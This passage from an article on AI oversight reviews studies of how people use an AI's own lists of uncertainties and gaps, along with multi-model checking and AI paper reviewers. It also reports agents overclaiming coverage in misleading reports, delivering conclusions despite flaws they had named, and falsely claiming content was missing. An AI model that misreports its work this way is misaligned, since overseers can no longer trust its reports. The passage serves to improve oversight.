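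Other explanations do lead people to accept errors. In a study by Jain and colleagues, people who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and judgement did worse on the sentences it had rated wrongly than people who worked without help. Showing only search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right and left it about the same where it was wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also found that people relied more on an AI when they saw its explanations, and less when they saw retrieved passages. It is therefore probably safer to accompany an item on a gap list with the relevant passage than with a paragraph of argument. Someone still has to read the passage, because earlier work reviewed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found that citations can raise trust even when they give weak support.

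General expressions of doubt are less helpful still. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier finding that hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. Readers also disagree about what hedges mean. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also take the word to mean a higher probability when it describes a more serious outcome, such as deafness rather than insomnia. Two overseers reading the same list could easily check different items first.

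Telling people about a system's limitations in advance also has little effect. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions and warned some of them that rotating or blurring an image could change the AI's prediction. The set of 15 cases that people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the system's performance, and what they had read beforehand explained only another 3%. The match didn't improve as people saw more cases, so the 31% doesn't mean that they learned from them.

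### Asking other models

An overseer could also ask another model to look for the gaps. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried two ways of doing this in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*. In the first, other models comment on an answer and a judge model decides whether to withhold it. In the second, other models propose different answers and write a passage supporting each. If the original model changes its answer in most cases, the system withholds the original answer. With the woman's tax return, a passage arguing that she can deduct her donation might make the model change its figure, and she would then know to check that rule.

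The table shows how often each method correctly decided whether to give or withhold an answer on MMLU, a test of academic subjects.

| Method | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether it needs more information | 59.0% | 54.6% |
| Compare several of the model's own answers | 65.6% | 74.3% |
| Get comments from other models | 67.6% | 66.0% |
| Show it conflicting passages from other models | 55.2% | 60.2% |

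These models are now old. At least one of the methods that use several models performed best in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, but for ChatGPT, comparing its own answers worked better than consulting other models. A fair test of an outside reviewer should therefore compare it with spending the same money on more answers from the original model, and allow the same amount of human time for checking what each method finds.

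In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a second agent to review proposed software fixes. The agents solved between 22% and 35% of 100 tasks, depending on the model, but ordinary reviewers running the same models predicted success rates of 61% to 77%. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs made it less overconfident. The AUROC for separating good fixes from bad ones rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and fell from 0.58 to 0.55 for GPT-5.2 Codex, but both changes could be due to chance. A bug-finding review cost $0.52 on average and an ordinary one $0.23, so an overseer could instead run two ordinary reviews for about the same price.

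Agreement between models is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict whether work on each task would succeed before it began. All three made the same prediction for 87% of tasks, but they were right about only 13% of those.

### What 45 scientists made of AI reviewers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on outside reviewers. For the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some came from the journals' human reviewers and others from three AI agents, which could read the papers' supplementary files and code.

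| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

An AI reviewer can find real problems that people miss. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing that a human reviewer had raised, and 82% of those were correct. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have helped them leave out weak ones.

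A second AI reviewer adds less than a second human reviewer, because AI reviewers tend to notice the same things. Two criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. On average, one AI reviewer raised 27% of the points in a human review. Three such reviewers would together raise about 61% if they were independent, but the three AI reviewers raised only 46%.

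These reviewers also reported that something was missing when the paper contained it, an error that matters for gap lists. The scientists noted this in 37 comments, but commenting was optional, so the count doesn't show how common the error is. In one case, an AI reviewer wrote that a study of air pollution in China hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models, and quoted the paper as evidence. The paper described the correction, with an equation, in lines 489 to 496. A specific complaint with a quotation can therefore still be false, though a reader can sometimes find this out with a text search.

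A list's length alone is no better a guide to its quality. Kim and colleagues also tested newer reviewers, with an AI judge in place of the scientists. One tool running Claude Opus 4.7 made 18.6 criticisms per paper, with a precision of 58% and a recall of 41%. The researchers' own tool, running the same model with a limit of five criticisms, made 4.7 per paper, with a precision of 71% and a recall of 39%. The first tool made about four times as many criticisms but found almost the same share of the problems. However, when the researchers raised their tool's limit from 5 to 15 with GPT-5.4, recall rose from 27% to 42% and precision didn't fall.

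### Cheap hypotheses or false reassurance?

The case for using gap lists is that they take almost no effort to produce and readers can discard the wrong items. In the example of 200 claims, 16 of the 20 listed claims are correct, but checking those 20 still finds four times as many errors as checking 20 at random. The phone agents that wrote down unresolved details before starting work asked many unnecessary questions but still completed more tasks correctly. However, models' statements about their own weaknesses gave Zeng and colleagues' safety auditor only a small advantage.

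The argument against such lists is that readers may check only the listed gaps and miss the errors that the model gave no warning about, such as last year's donation rule. Training may not remove this danger, because in OpenAI's work on confessions, the model hadn't recognised or had misunderstood most of the faults it left out.

Which side is right depends largely on whether the list changes which claims a reader checks or reduces how many. Checking only the 20 listed claims finds four errors. A reader who would otherwise have checked 50 of the 200 claims at random would have found 2.5 on average, so the list helps. A reader who would have checked 100 would have found five, so checking only the list finds one fewer. If that reader still checks 100 claims but starts with the listed ones, the expected number of errors found rises to 4 + 80 × 0.033 = 6.7. The user studies suggest that readers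 may check less, because people who saw explanations or detailed scores often looked at less of the evidence. An overseer can guard against this by deciding before reading the list how many claims to check.

### Rules for using a list

**An overseer can ask for the list before the work as well as after it.** For all three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, predictions made before the work separated success from failure slightly better than ordinary reviews afterwards, although each difference could be due to chance. In one task, an agent that hadn't yet seen a fix gave it a 45% chance of success. The main risk it named was not knowing the exact setting that the browser engine required. A reviewer running the same model then saw the finished fix, called its logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the fix failed. An overseer who keeps the first list can later ask whether each item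 on it was resolved.

**An overseer can supply the listed items and see whether the answer changes.** The information should come from a document or a person, because DeepSeek's own definitions of terms barely improved its answers, whereas the real definitions helped a great deal. If the woman supplies her age, other income and retirement contributions and the tax figure stays the same in several runs, she has ruled out three explanations for an error, but the figure could still be wrong.

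An overseer can check an agent's claims of coverage against the log. The misleading reports in OverclaimBench are reason enough to have a program list the files that the agent never opened. Claims that something is missing need a similar check against the source, as the 37 comments from the scientists show.

**An overseer can require a response to each serious flaw.** In AutoResearchEval, agents often named a serious flaw and delivered the same conclusion anyway. The overseer can insist that the agent fix the flaw, show evidence that it is harmless, or weaken the claim. Someone who knows the field should decide which flaws are serious. In 46 comments, the scientists complained that AI reviewers were too harsh or asked for work outside a paper's scope. In another 54, they said a reviewer had ignored the norms of the field. For example, one AI reviewer criticised a particle physics paper for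 not publishing details that CERN researchers normally keep internal.

An overseer can estimate what share of its gaps a model lists by planting some in ordinary jobs and counting how many it reports. A few successes prove little. Even with 30 planted gaps, a model that misses 10% of such gaps on average has about a 4% chance of listing them all. The test should include recent rule changes as well as deleted facts, which are easier for the model to notice.
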